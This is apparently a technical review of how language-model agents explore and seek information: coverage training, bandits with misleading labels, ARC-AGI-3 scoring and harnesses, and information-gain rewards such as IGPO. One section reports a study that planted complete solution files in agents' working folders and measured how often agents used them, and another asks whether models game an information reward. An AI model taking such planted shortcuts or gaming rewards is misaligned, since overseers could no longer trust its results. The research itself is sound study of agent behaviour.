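Training Qwen3-4B on task success alone cut its coverage from 28.5% to 18.8%. Much of the drop came from the model stopping sooner. In ScienceWorld, it took half as many steps as it had before training and covered less than half as much. In one bedroom, an agent with only task training typed "done" after a single step, then wrote in its summary that it needed to explore.

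This differs slightly from the failure Norman and Clune describe, in which training discourages exploration because exploring loses reward. The task training never included an episode without a goal, so the model may have learned that an episode with nothing to do is over.

Notes from the five weaker explorers made Qwen3-4B perform slightly worse. A small model can't easily ignore vague or mistaken notes in its prompt, whereas an ideal agent would ignore anything unhelpful, so free information couldn't hurt it. Among those five, notes from explorers with higher coverage weren't less harmful. Coverage counts every checkpoint equally, whether or not it matters for the later task, so it has the same weakness as information gain about the whole environment. Claude Opus 4.5's notes helped most, but a stronger model also writes better notes, and the experiment doesn't separate that effect from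 better exploration.

Rewarding models for results doesn't always make them stop looking for information. In *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026) generated 3,300 simulated workplaces, each built on a mathematical problem that a program had already solved. An agent managing stock, for example, has to look up the demand for each product before deciding what to order. In the optimisation problems, a score of 0 matches a simple policy that never looks anything up, and 1 matches the best possible result with full knowledge.

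Shen and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the final score alone, with no bonus for gathering information. Its average score on five kinds of problem rose from 0.204 to 0.815, and in the published examples, the trained model looked up more information before acting where that was useful. The tasks required hidden information, so rewarding results also rewarded finding it. Exploring also sacrificed little in most of these problems, so the model didn't have to get through an early period in which exploring only reduced its reward.

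### Exploring first and acting afterwards

*Look Before You Leap* also trained models to explore. In its main version, five task attempts alternate with one goal-free attempt that earns the coverage score as its reward. At test time, the agent either starts on the task at once or explores first, writes a summary and then acts. These are Qwen3-4B's average success rates across the three environments:

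| Training of Qwen3-4B | Acts at once | Explores first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Task reward only | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Coverage reward only | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Both | 77.2% | 79.5% |

The model trained on both rewards did best when it explored first, beating the best result from task training by 5.6 points. It was already 3.3 points ahead without an exploration phase, so most of the benefit came from training, and exploring the particular environment added the other 2.3. Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar pattern, scoring 68.4% after task training, 70.9% after training on both rewards, and 73.1% when it also explored first.

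The failed runs suggest that exploration training helped the model avoid repeating actions and recover from errors. In those runs, the model trained only on tasks repeated an action 63.4% of the time and never recovered from an error. With exploration training, it repeated 24.9% of its actions and recovered from 20.1% of errors. One task-trained agent spent its last five steps trying to cool a mug with a fridge it wasn't standing next to, and got the reply "Nothing happens" each time. An agent that had explored a similar kitchen had already learned that it had to walk to the fridge first.

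Exploring should matter most where the environment differs from what the model learned in training. To test this, the experimenters moved objects in ALFWorld, changed which containers started closed, and added decoys. The task-trained model's success rate dropped sharply, while the drop was smallest for the model trained on both rewards when it explored first.

In all of these tests, exploration steps didn't count against the task, and the agent gave up no reward to take them. A gain of 2.3 points is worth having under those conditions, but it might not be if each step cost money or used up time for the task. Short exploration could also be worse than none, since notes from explorers limited to ten steps lowered the success rate of the model that received them.

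### Finding the answer and leaving it

Coverage measures what an agent has seen, not what it uses. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, measured the two separately by placing complete solutions where agents would come across them. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, the solution was in a file named solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps such as email and calendars, the list of available commands included one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

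| Share of all runs | Terminal-Bench: found | Used | SWE-Bench: found | Used | AppWorld: found | Used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.2% | 37.1% | 98.2% | 17.4% | 97.5% | 0.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 78.6% | 49.9% | 53.4% | 5.9% | 100% | 0.3% |
| Command A Reasoning, fine-tuned | 79.7% | 50.3% | 93.9% | 14.8% | 90.8% | 6.3% |

The usage percentages are shares of all runs. Among Terminal-Bench runs in which the agent found the file, GLM-4.7 and Command A Reasoning used it about 63% of the time, and gpt-oss-120b used it 46% of the time. The claim that agents generally ignore what they find is therefore exaggerated for Terminal-Bench, though accurate for AppWorld.

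Information has no value unless it changes a choice, as the success rates show. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b solved 44.5% of tasks without the planted file, 55.9% with it, and 81.7% when the prompt also told it to find and run the file. The file could therefore have added about 37 points, but the model gained only 11 without that prompt. In AppWorld its success rate rose from 40.5% to 43.1%, but it called the solution command in only 0.5% of runs, so nearly all of that rise must be chance. GLM-4.7's rate fell by a point.

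To check whether the agents suspected a trap, Engländer and colleagues had a language model read what gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.7 wrote in the three turns after each sighting. It found no case of suspicion in any of the three benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, when gpt-oss-120b found the file but didn't use it, its reasoning didn't mention the file half the time, and in another 45% of cases it mentioned the file and moved on. This is good evidence that the agents didn't openly suspect a trap, but a model trained not to cheat could avoid an answer file without writing down why.

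The file's name made little difference. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b opened the solution file just as often when it was called README.md. On SWE-Bench, it opened a file called SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md in only 7% of runs.

A message asking gpt-oss-120b to reflect when it first saw the file made more difference, raising its use of the file from 37% to 53% of runs. More reasoning also helped. The model used the file in 11% of runs at its lowest reasoning setting and 37% at its highest. The 37% came from a prompt that told the agent to investigate every file it discovered, and with the plain prompt it used the file in only 23% of runs.

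Engländer and colleagues argue that whatever makes agents more curious also makes them better at ordinary tasks. Their results support this for prompts but not for tools. Giving gpt-oss-120b a dedicated file editor on SWE-Bench reduced the share of runs in which it used the planted solution from 17.4% to 11.3%, but raised its success rate from 46.9% to 50.9%. When surprises are rare, a good routine can help an agent more than noticing them does.

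Narrow training may have a similar effect. Command A Reasoning solved more of the original AppWorld tasks on the first attempt after training on AppWorld (43.8%) than after training on a broader set of terminal tasks (34.7%). Given ten attempts, it solved slightly fewer after the AppWorld training (62.0%) than after the broader training (64.3%). This fits a model that keeps trying the same few approaches, though the gap is small. Engländer and colleagues also tried three kinds of fine-tuning meant to make agents use surprising information, but none worked.

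Shen and colleagues' workplaces give another measure of how little information is worth to an agent that can't use it. They presented the same five kinds of problem in three ways:

| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Whole problem written out, one answer | 0.962 | 0.992 |
| Step by step, all figures given at the start | 0.231 | 0.875 |
| Step by step, figures hidden until looked up | 0.204 | 0.815 |

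Before training, giving the model every figure raised its score by only 0.027, because it could solve the written problem but couldn't carry out a plan over a series of decisions that used up a shared budget. After training, the same information raised its score by 0.060. Training mostly improved the model's skill at acting over many steps, which also made the information more useful to it. The larger Qwen3.7-Max had the same difficulty, scoring 0.999 on the written problems and 0.429 on those with hidden figures.

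### Stopping too early and too late

An agent that looks things up still has to decide when to stop. Shen and colleagues publish pairs of runs in which Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, before training, made opposite mistakes.

In one task, the model had to stock a shop over seven periods from a single budget. It could reveal how the profit on each of eight items would change over time. The untrained model did this for four items and then started buying. It had seen that item 7 would become very profitable later, but by then it had 4 units of budget left and couldn't afford it, and it scored 0. The trained model checked all eight items, planned all seven periods and scored 1.

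In another task, the model could inspect any of 14 candidates, each for a fee, and then claim one. The untrained and trained models both found a candidate worth 93.29 early on and eventually claimed it. The untrained model first inspected all the others "to ensure I'm not missing a better option", paid 134 in fees and ended at −40.71. The trained model stopped after eight inspections, paid 27 in fees and ended at 66.29.

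The last six inspections therefore cost 107, or about 18 each. An inspection at that cost is worthwhile only if the chance of finding a better candidate, multiplied by the average improvement, exceeds 18. With a 20% chance, better candidates would have to be worth about 90 more than the leader on average, or almost twice as much. The trained model reasoned similarly that another inspection would reduce its net value unless it found something far above 93.29, which seemed unlikely.

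These pairs illustrate the two errors but don't show how often they happen. Across all the paid-inspection problems, training raised the average score only from 0.310 to 0.376. No agent could reach the maximum score without knowing in advance which candidate to inspect, but the small rise suggests that the trained model was still generally far from stopping at the right time. It improved much more, from 0.350 to 0.767, in a problem where it saw options one by one and couldn't return to those it had passed.

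A model can also stop exploring before its first observation if an option's name seems to show which is best. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave language models a bandit with three arms that gave fixed rewards of 75, 50 and 25. They named the arms with random strings or with rank labels such as "Highest" and "Lowest", and sometimes swapped the labels of the best and worst arms. Regret ranges from 0 for always pulling the best arm to 1 for always pulling the worst.

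| Regret, plain bandit version | Random names | Accurate rank labels | Misleading rank labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

The upper-confidence-bound algorithm UCB1, which has no access to the options' names, had a regret of 0.15. Qwen3-32B could match this when the options had random names, so it was able to explore, but it mostly didn't explore when they had rank labels. In a version of the task about recommending clothes, OLMo-3.1-32B chose the worst option in every round of every run when the labels were misleading.

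If rank labels are accurate often enough, an agent does better to believe them than to check. On these figures, Qwen3-32B would do better by trusting labels that were right more than about 80% of the time. But each arm's payoff was fixed, so one pull of each arm would have revealed the best one, at a total loss of 75, only one and a half times the loss from a single pull of the worst arm. In all but a very short game, a model that was even slightly unsure of the labels should have checked.

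Austin and colleagues also found that OLMo and Qwen3 were much more likely to try another arm after a negative reward than after a positive one. A model that has never seen the other arms may treat a payoff of 25 as a success and −25 as a failure. Warning the models that names might mislead and also telling them to explore made them try more arms. With only ten runs per condition, small differences between models mean little, but the gap between 0.00 and 0.79 is far too large to be chance.

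### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, removes most of these cues. An agent plays an unfamiliar turn-based game and must work out the rules, the controls and the goal by acting. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people solved all 135 games without instructions.

The score depends on the number of actions. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the agent needs $a$, it earns

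$$\min\left\{1,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right\}$$

for that level. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels have more weight. Only moves that change the state of the game count, so an agent can think for as long as it likes.

This scoring rule penalizes exploration, which the coverage tests do not. If an agent needs $h$ moves to carry out a solution and spends another $h$ finding it, it loses three quarters of the level's score. The human players had to explore too, so the baseline allows for some exploration, but an agent that tries every button many times will score almost nothing even if it wins.

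At launch, the best frontier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%. GPT-5.4 scored 0.26%, and Grok-4.20 scored zero. The organisers planned to cut agents off at five times the human number of actions. Under that limit, any completed level earns at least 4%, so scores this low mean that the models completed very few levels, not that they completed many levels slowly.

Scores then rose quickly. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a newsletter article, lists 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July 2026. The later results come in pairs, because they depend on the *harness*, the software that passes observations to the model and returns its moves:

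| Model | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Those in the last three rows come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on results released on 4 December. GPT-6 Astra ran at the "max" reasoning setting with the standard harness and at "high" with the other.

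At its max setting and with its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. ARC Prize tested roughly 500 members of the public and took the median of those who completed each level. That is an easier standard than the baseline The Decoder described at launch, the second-best of ten first-time players. Even so, ARC Prize was wrong to expect that AI systems would keep needing more exploration than people after they learned to solve the games.

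### What memory contributes

An observation can improve a later choice only if the agent still has it then. With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and shortens long conversations by *compaction*, which summarises older material instead of dropping it.

Keeping its reasoning can determine whether a model makes any progress. In one game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). A model that writes notes has to guess which details will matter before it understands the game. If it guesses wrong, it must take more actions to rediscover what it left out, which greatly lowers its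 score because the scoring formula uses a square.

GPT-6 Astra's results show how far better memory can make up for less reasoning. With the standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% at the low reasoning setting to 62.7% at max. With the harness that added preserved reasoning and compaction, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", the score rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. There should be little hidden reasoning to preserve at that setting, so the fuller record of the game probably accounts for much of the gain, though ARC Prize didn't test preserved reasoning and compaction separately. On games the model solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the second, presumably because it didn't have to work out the same things again.

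Good notes can partly serve the same purpose. GPT-6 Astra developed a shorthand for recording where each control was, what it did and which moves were still to come. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% with the standard harness, which shows that a model can do well when it chooses its own notes. An earlier study, *Exploring exploration with foundation agents in interactive environments* (2025), found that language models in a game with a hidden causal structure struggled to improve between trials until prompts told them to summarise their observations regularly. Alexis Fox and colleagues, who won the ARC Prize's 2026 award for papers, instead gave a model a complete record of its observations and actions and let it search that record with code.

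There was some dispute about which harness is fair. ARC Prize uses the standard one to compare companies' models on equal terms. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet ruled out software built for the benchmark but accepted general settings that any customer can use. That distinction seems right for the question here, because preserved reasoning contains nothing about the games except what the model found out by playing. A hand-built strategy can include its designers' knowledge of a game. With one such strategy, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the designers knew and 0% on one they didn't.

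### What closed, deterministic games leave untested

An agent may take few actions because it explores efficiently or because it has less to find out. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that training on similar puzzles may explain part of the model's lead. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before its first move, but scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. A model that guesses the rules correctly does well without exploring, as Qwen3-32B did when given accurate labels.

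The games are also deterministic, so the same move in the same position always has the same effect. One try can show what a button does, just as one pull reveals the type of the risky arm. An agent never has to decide whether a surprising result was due to chance or how many times to repeat a test. The mechanics and goals are closed-ended, and ARC Prize says that the games don't represent the complexity of the real world. A wrong move in a game wastes actions, while a wrong command on a company's server can permanently destroy data.

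The games also don't offer a safe reward to give up. An agent that doesn't know the goal has nothing to exploit at first, so it has every reason to explore. It never has to choose between a method that already works fairly well and a search for a better one. The tests with planted solutions come closer to that choice, because those agents had a task and a routine for doing it. But Engländer and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and Command A Reasoning, and we can't tell from a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 whether GPT-6.2 Astra would stop its work to open the file.

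## Rewarding language models for the information they gain

A language model often needs several searches to answer a question, but ordinary training methods such as GRPO score only the final answer. *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (Wang, Dai et al., 2025) describes a model that had to find the birthday of Augusta Marie of Holstein-Gottorp's mother. Its first search returned a general biography, its second gave the mother's name, and its third found the date. The answer was right, so GRPO would give all three searches the same credit. In another run, the model found a useful birth date but then concluded that the director born earlier was the younger one. GRPO would discourage the useful search along with the faulty reasoning.

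Rewarding correct answers can also reward searches that didn't help. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, checked 9,000 training questions against a widely used copy of Wikipedia and found that it lacked supporting articles for 3,321 of them. A model in training still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once, presumably often from memory, and its searches got full credit. Adding the missing articles raised test scores by 2 to 6 points, more than the choice of training method did.

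One remedy is to reward each search for what it reveals. DREAM did this for agents that had to identify their environment, and IGPO, a method by Wang and colleagues, does it for models that search for answers to questions.

### How IGPO credits a search

In IGPO, a turn consists of some reasoning, a search and the results. After each turn, the training program calculates how likely the model would be to write the correct answer if it had to answer at that point. For a question $q$, a correct answer $a$ with $L$ tokens, and a record $o_{\leq t}$ of everything up to turn $t$, it computes

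$$\ell_t = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} \log \pi_\theta(a_j \mid q, o_{\leq t}, a_{<j}), \qquad g_t = \ell_t - \ell_{t-1}.$$

The turn's gain $g_t$ is the rise in the average log-probability of the correct answer's tokens. The model doesn't see this answer while it searches. The program can score all the turns in a single pass, which adds less than 0.02% to the training time.

The three searches about Augusta Marie's mother had gains of −0.39, 0.45 and 0.78. The first reduced the typical probability of each answer token by about a third, the second raised it by 57%, and the third more than doubled it.

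The program then combines these gains with the reward for the final answer. The two are on different scales, so it normalises them separately, subtracting the average across 16 attempts at the same question and dividing by the standard deviation. If $\tilde r_k$ is the normalised gain of turn $k$, or the normalised final reward when $k$ is the last turn $T$, the credit for turn $t$ is

$$\tilde R_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{k-t}\, \tilde r_k .$$

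Wang and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 1, so each search also gets full credit for all later rewards. Before normalisation and without the final reward, the three searches would get 0.84, 1.23 and 0.78. The first gets positive credit even though its own gain was negative. When all 16 attempts fail, the final rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from GRPO, but the gains usually still differ, so with IGPO it can learn which searches came closer.

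This gain isn't quite information gain as defined earlier, and *IG-Search* (2026) makes the same point about its own, similar measure. Information gain is an average over everything the agent might observe and is never negative, while $g_t$ measures the change in the probability of one known answer. If the model's probabilities were well calibrated, the average rise in the log-probability of the whole answer would equal the information gain, as it does for a forecaster with a logarithmic score. But a language model's probabilities may not be well calibrated.

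The formula contains the correct answer, so IGPO can train only on questions that have one. It can also penalize a valid answer when a question is ambiguous. For "Who is the author of Childhood?", the training data gave Leo Tolstoy as the answer. When the model settled on Nathalie Sarraute, who also wrote a book of that name, its gain was −0.81. GRPO would also have discouraged the whole attempt because its answer didn't match the reference answer, but IGPO adds the negative gain to that penalty, so a faulty reference answer does more harm. Still, IGPO scored higher than GRPO on 48.3% of the test questions and lower on only 3.6%.

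### Results and an independent test

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models to use Google and tested them on seven sets of questions. The scores are average F1, which measures the overlap in words between the model's answer and the reference answer:

| Reward | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only (GRPO) | 32.3 | 51.9 |
| Information gain only | 34.6 | 53.5 |
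| Both (IGPO) | 48.9 | 60.2 |

The smaller model improved most, probably because it more often failed every attempt at a question. The model trained on information gain alone did slightly better than the one trained on final answers. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that models don't game the reward. It at least shows that whatever raised information gain in these runs also helped the models answer.

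Related methods also report improvements. *TIPS* (Xie et al., 2026) also rewards individual turns, and it improved a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's F1 by 13.6% relative to PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. *A²TGPO* (2026) compares each information gain only with gains at the same turn number, and rescales the totals so that early turns don't count for more just because more turns follow them.

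Zhao and colleagues' comparison was less favourable to IGPO. They trained models with IGPO and with a final-answer reward, using the same software and questions, and measured the share of answers that exactly matched the reference. IGPO did better in only one of five settings, by half a percentage point. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the larger model in Wang and colleagues' tests, IGPO scored 33.8% against 45.2% for the final-answer reward with one format for search commands, and 38.1% against 39.6% with another. With a version of the model that had no instruction training, IGPO scored 29.7% against 45.5%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this version was too weak for its probabilities to reflect what a search had found.

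Their agents could make at most four searches, while Wang and colleagues allowed up to ten turns. Credit for individual turns should matter more in longer searches, which may explain part of the difference.

IGPO also changed how the models searched. Qwen3-8B made three searches per question after IGPO training, compared with two after training on final answers, and its searches overlapped more (40% compared with 4%). It also found more of the relevant documents (43% compared with 37%), but no more than the untrained model did. Unlike DREAM, IGPO does not subtract a small penalty at every step, so its training gives a model little incentive to stop while another search might still raise the probability of the answer.

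### Gains that don't come from the search

The record that IGPO scores includes the model's own reasoning. If the model guesses the right answer from memory and writes it down before a search, the probability of that answer rises. The guess may help the model answer, but the turn gets credit even if the search finds nothing.

Several methods try to isolate how much the search contributed. IG-Search compares the probability of the answer given the documents the model found with its probability given random documents. *Dr. Free* (2026) rewards a model for writing training questions for search agents. It gives credit only if the full evidence makes the answer more likely than any of several shortcuts does, including having no documents.

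*InfoPO* (2026) trains agents that talk to users, and rewards them according to how much a user's reply changes their next action compared with what they would do if the reply were hidden. This needs no reference answer, but a reply can change an action without improving it, so an agent could earn credit for broad questions whose answers always affect what it does next. InfoPO combines this reward with the final outcome to keep it tied to the task, and gives information more weight when the outcomes in a group barely differ.

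### Reading evidence and choosing branches

*CIGPO* (Dou, 2026) adapts IGPO to a model that chooses documents to read from a fixed set. A frozen copy of the model calculates the probability of the correct answer from the question and the documents alone. The trained model therefore can't raise its gain by writing a guess, and the measure doesn't shift as training changes the model.

Dou trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document. After 50 training steps, GRPO and CIGPO had almost the same F1, 0.430 and 0.429. GRPO then collapsed, and by step 150 every answer it gave broke the required format. All the answers got the same penalty, so no attempt scored higher than another and training could not recover. CIGPO reached an F1 of 0.518 by step 200.

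It is unclear how much of this depended on information. Dou compared only two attempts per question, and two attempts are much more likely to be equally bad than 16 are. Dou acknowledges that any reward that varied between attempts might have prevented the collapse, but the study didn't test an alternative. Successful runs had a higher total gain than runs with wrong answers (4.06 versus 2.10), but this could be because their questions were easier. The model also became less precise, with exact matches falling from 24.2% to 15.0% over the last 100 training steps.

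Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization*, use the gain mainly to decide where to spend computation during training. Their method, IGRPO, grows a tree of partly finished searches. Let $s(h)$ be the typical probability of each answer token after the partial search $h$. The value of $h$ is the average of $s(h)$ and the latest rise in it, and the chance that the program extends $h$ next is

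$$p(h) = \frac{e^{\gamma\,\mathrm{val}(h)}}{\sum_{h'} e^{\gamma\,\mathrm{val}(h')}} .$$

Here $\gamma$ sets how strongly the program favours promising branches. If three branches have values of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, a $\gamma$ of 1 gives them chances of 44%, 29% and 27%. A $\gamma$ of 5 gives the best branch 82%. The model then learns from the final answers, but branches that end without an answer are scored by their total gain.

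With a 3-billion-parameter model, IGRPO answered 39.9% of questions exactly right across seven question sets. IGPO scored 36.3%, also ahead of the 32.5% for Search-R1, which rewards only final answers. When the program extended branches at random, IGRPO's score fell to 35.5%, so the tree alone didn't produce the improvement. Setting $\gamma$ to 5 also gave lower scores than setting it to 1 on most sets, probably because the program neglected other branches.

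IGRPO takes about 20% longer per training step than IGPO. On the four sets whose questions require several facts, giving IGPO six attempts per question instead of five, which adds about as much work, reduced IGRPO's lead from 3.2 points to 0.9. But models trained with IGRPO generally made fewer searches than those trained with IGPO, averaging 1.94 instead of 2.39 on the hardest set. Because IGRPO mostly uses the gain to choose branches and doesn't reward it directly, training does less to encourage extra searches that only raise the gain.

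### Penalising only repetition

Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, use a simpler signal that needs no correct answer. If the text an agent receives after an action exactly matches an earlier observation from that episode, the agent is penalized by one fortieth of the reward for success. It gets no reward for new observations, because rewarding novelty could distract it from its task.

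In ALFWorld, the set of household tasks, actions that can't work all produce the same error message. The first failure is free because the message is new, but every later one brings a penalty. Dupty and colleagues trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 steps with identical settings apart from the penalty. In rooms that neither had seen during training, they behaved very differently:

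| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that repeated an earlier observation | 61.8% | 36.6% |
| Episodes in which the agent found the target object | 64.8% | 85.9% |
| Impossible actions after the first, per episode | 10.1 | 5.1 |

The agent with the penalty also completed more tasks. After 300 steps, it reached 94.0% on ALFWorld and 78.3% on the shopping site WebShop, compared with published results of 86.7% and 65.0% for GiGPO.

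In a noisy or changing world, an exact match with an earlier observation is a poor test of whether a new one is informative. A second win from the same coin produces the same text as the first but is further evidence that the coin is good. Checking a light again is worthwhile if it might have changed, even if it hasn't. But a web page that displays the current time would always look new. Dupty and colleagues limit their claims to text environments with small, well-defined sets of actions, where these problems hardly arise.

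### What a question is worth before the answer

An agent that chooses a question can't know which answer it will get, so it has to go by the average over the possible answers. This is the information gain defined earlier, which studies of question asking call the *expected information gain*. For a question $\xi$ with possible answers $y$ about an unknown $\theta$, an equivalent formula is

$$\mathrm{EIG}(\xi) = H(y \mid \xi) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[H(y \mid \theta, \xi)\right].$$

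The expected information gain from a question is the uncertainty about its answer minus the uncertainty that would remain even if the agent knew $\theta$. A question whose answer is decided by a coin toss scores zero, because knowing $\theta$ wouldn't help the agent predict it.

Suppose a player has to identify one of eight equally likely animals, which is 3 bits of uncertainty. A yes-or-no question that splits them 4–4 leaves four animals, or 2 bits, whatever the answer, so it gains 1 bit. Guessing a single animal has a 1/8 chance of leaving no uncertainty and a 7/8 chance of leaving seven animals, or log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits, so the expected gain is 3 − 7/8 × 2.81 ≈ 0.54 bits. A player who keeps halving the list always knows the animal after three questions, while one who guesses animals one at a time needs 4.4 on average.

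IGPO scores an action by what it turned out to reveal, so luck affects the score. By that kind of measure, naming the right animal would gain 3 bits and naming a wrong one only 0.19 bits. The average is still 0.54 bits, but the score from a single game is a poor measure of how good the question was.

In *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models on the game of 20 Questions with expected information gain as part of the reward. The model lists possible targets, drops those that conflict with earlier answers, and estimates the answer to the new question for each remaining target. This part of the reward doesn't use the correct target, but it depends on the model's list, so a question can score well for dividing eight listed animals even when the target is an animal missing from the list.

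The rest of the reward depends on success over three turns. A correct guess earns 5 and any other question loses 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total reward for a question is

$$R = \mathrm{EIG} + \frac{r_1 + 0.9\,r_2 + 0.81\,r_3}{2.71} .$$

With eight animals left, halving the list and then guessing twice gives an expected reward of 1.02, while guessing three times gives 0.41. With two left, guessing one of them gains 1 bit, as does asking about a feature that separates them, but only the guess can win at once. The model rarely made specific guesses at first, so Hartmann and colleagues trained it on success alone for the first 20 of 40 epochs.

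The method more than doubled the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on animals and plants that hadn't appeared in training. A 14-billion-parameter model improved by 4.2 points on animals and 1.8 on plants. Both models were at least 25 times faster than a method that calculates the expected gain during play. In MediQ, a test in which a model questions a simulated patient, the smaller model's accuracy rose only from 46.7% to 47.6%, and the larger one's hardly changed.

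Hartmann and colleagues didn't test the two parts of the reward separately. The smaller model also began to make specific guesses earlier, which the reward for success encourages by itself, so we can't tell how much the reward for informative questions contributed.

### Asking or shooting

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) studied a version of Battleship in which a player must choose between learning and acting. On each turn, the Captain either fires at a square on an 8×8 board or asks a yes-or-no question of a Spotter, who can see the ships. The Captain gets up to 40 shots and 15 questions per game.

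Under their decision rule, the Captain picks the question with the highest expected gain, then estimates how likely the best shot would be to hit after the answer. The Captain asks the question when 0.95 times that probability exceeds the chance of a hit now. If the best shot currently has a 50% chance, the question has to raise the expected chance above 52.6%. Without the 0.95 factor, the Captain would ask whenever the answer was expected to improve the next shot at all.

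Asking more informative questions did little by itself to improve the models' targeting. When a program chose the most informative of several questions suggested by each model, it nearly eliminated redundant ones, which had made up 18.5% of Llama-4-Scout's questions and 14.6% of GPT-4o's. But the models' targeting scores, which range from 0 to 1 and reward both accuracy and finding every ship, rose by less than 0.03. The models still chose their own shots and made poor use of the answers.

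When the program also chose the shots and decided when to ask, Llama-4-Scout's score rose from 0.37 to 0.76 and GPT-4o's from 0.45 to 0.78. GPT-5 scored 0.72 without help. The program relied on a hand-written method for generating possible boards, so these results show the value of the calculation more than the skill of the two models. GPT-5 and the 42 human players asked about eight questions per game, while the two weaker models asked 14 or 15 without the program, most of them early in the game.

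Picking the question with the most immediate gain can also be a bad plan. Suppose a model has two searches left and 16 equally likely answers. It could use each search to halve the list, which would leave four answers and a 25% chance of guessing right. Or it could first look up a name, which would leave all 16 answers equally likely, and then use the name to find the page with the answer. A greedy model never looks up the name, because the immediate gain is zero.

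Whether training can teach the better plan depends on how many steps back it assigns credit for a gain. CIGPO rewards each document only for its own gain, so finding the name would earn nothing from the page it led to. IGPO would credit the search for the name with the full gain from the page. Hartmann and colleagues count the information from only one question, but their reward for success would also credit finding the name if the model gave the right answer within three turns.

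## When seeking information does not pay

IGPO rewards a search when it makes a known correct answer more likely. An agent in an unfamiliar place usually has no such answer, so designers have often rewarded it for surprise instead. The agent learns to predict what it will see next, and its prediction error becomes its reward. This draws the agent to new places because they are hard to predict, but it can also draw the agent to static on a television screen for the same reason.

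### Surprise without information

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding prediction error in 1991 and soon had problems with random environments, according to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021). In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents that were rewarded only for prediction error. The better version scored more points than random play in 75% of 48 Atari games. They suggest that game designers tend to put points where there are new things to find.

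Burda and colleagues built a maze of nine rooms with a single reward in the room farthest from the start. Agents trained on that reward alone never found it, while agents that were also rewarded for surprise typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agents an action that changed the channel at random. The agents rewarded for surprise learned drastically more slowly, although some eventually reached the goal consistently.

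More practice at prediction doesn't fix this, because even a perfect model can't predict a random picture. Information gain, however, shrinks as the agent learns. Suppose an agent watches tosses of a coin and initially considers every bias equally likely. The first toss brings 1 bit of surprise and 0.28 bits of information about the bias. After 100 tosses, half of them heads, the next one still brings 1 bit of surprise but only 0.007 bits of information. An agent rewarded for information would soon have little reason to keep watching.

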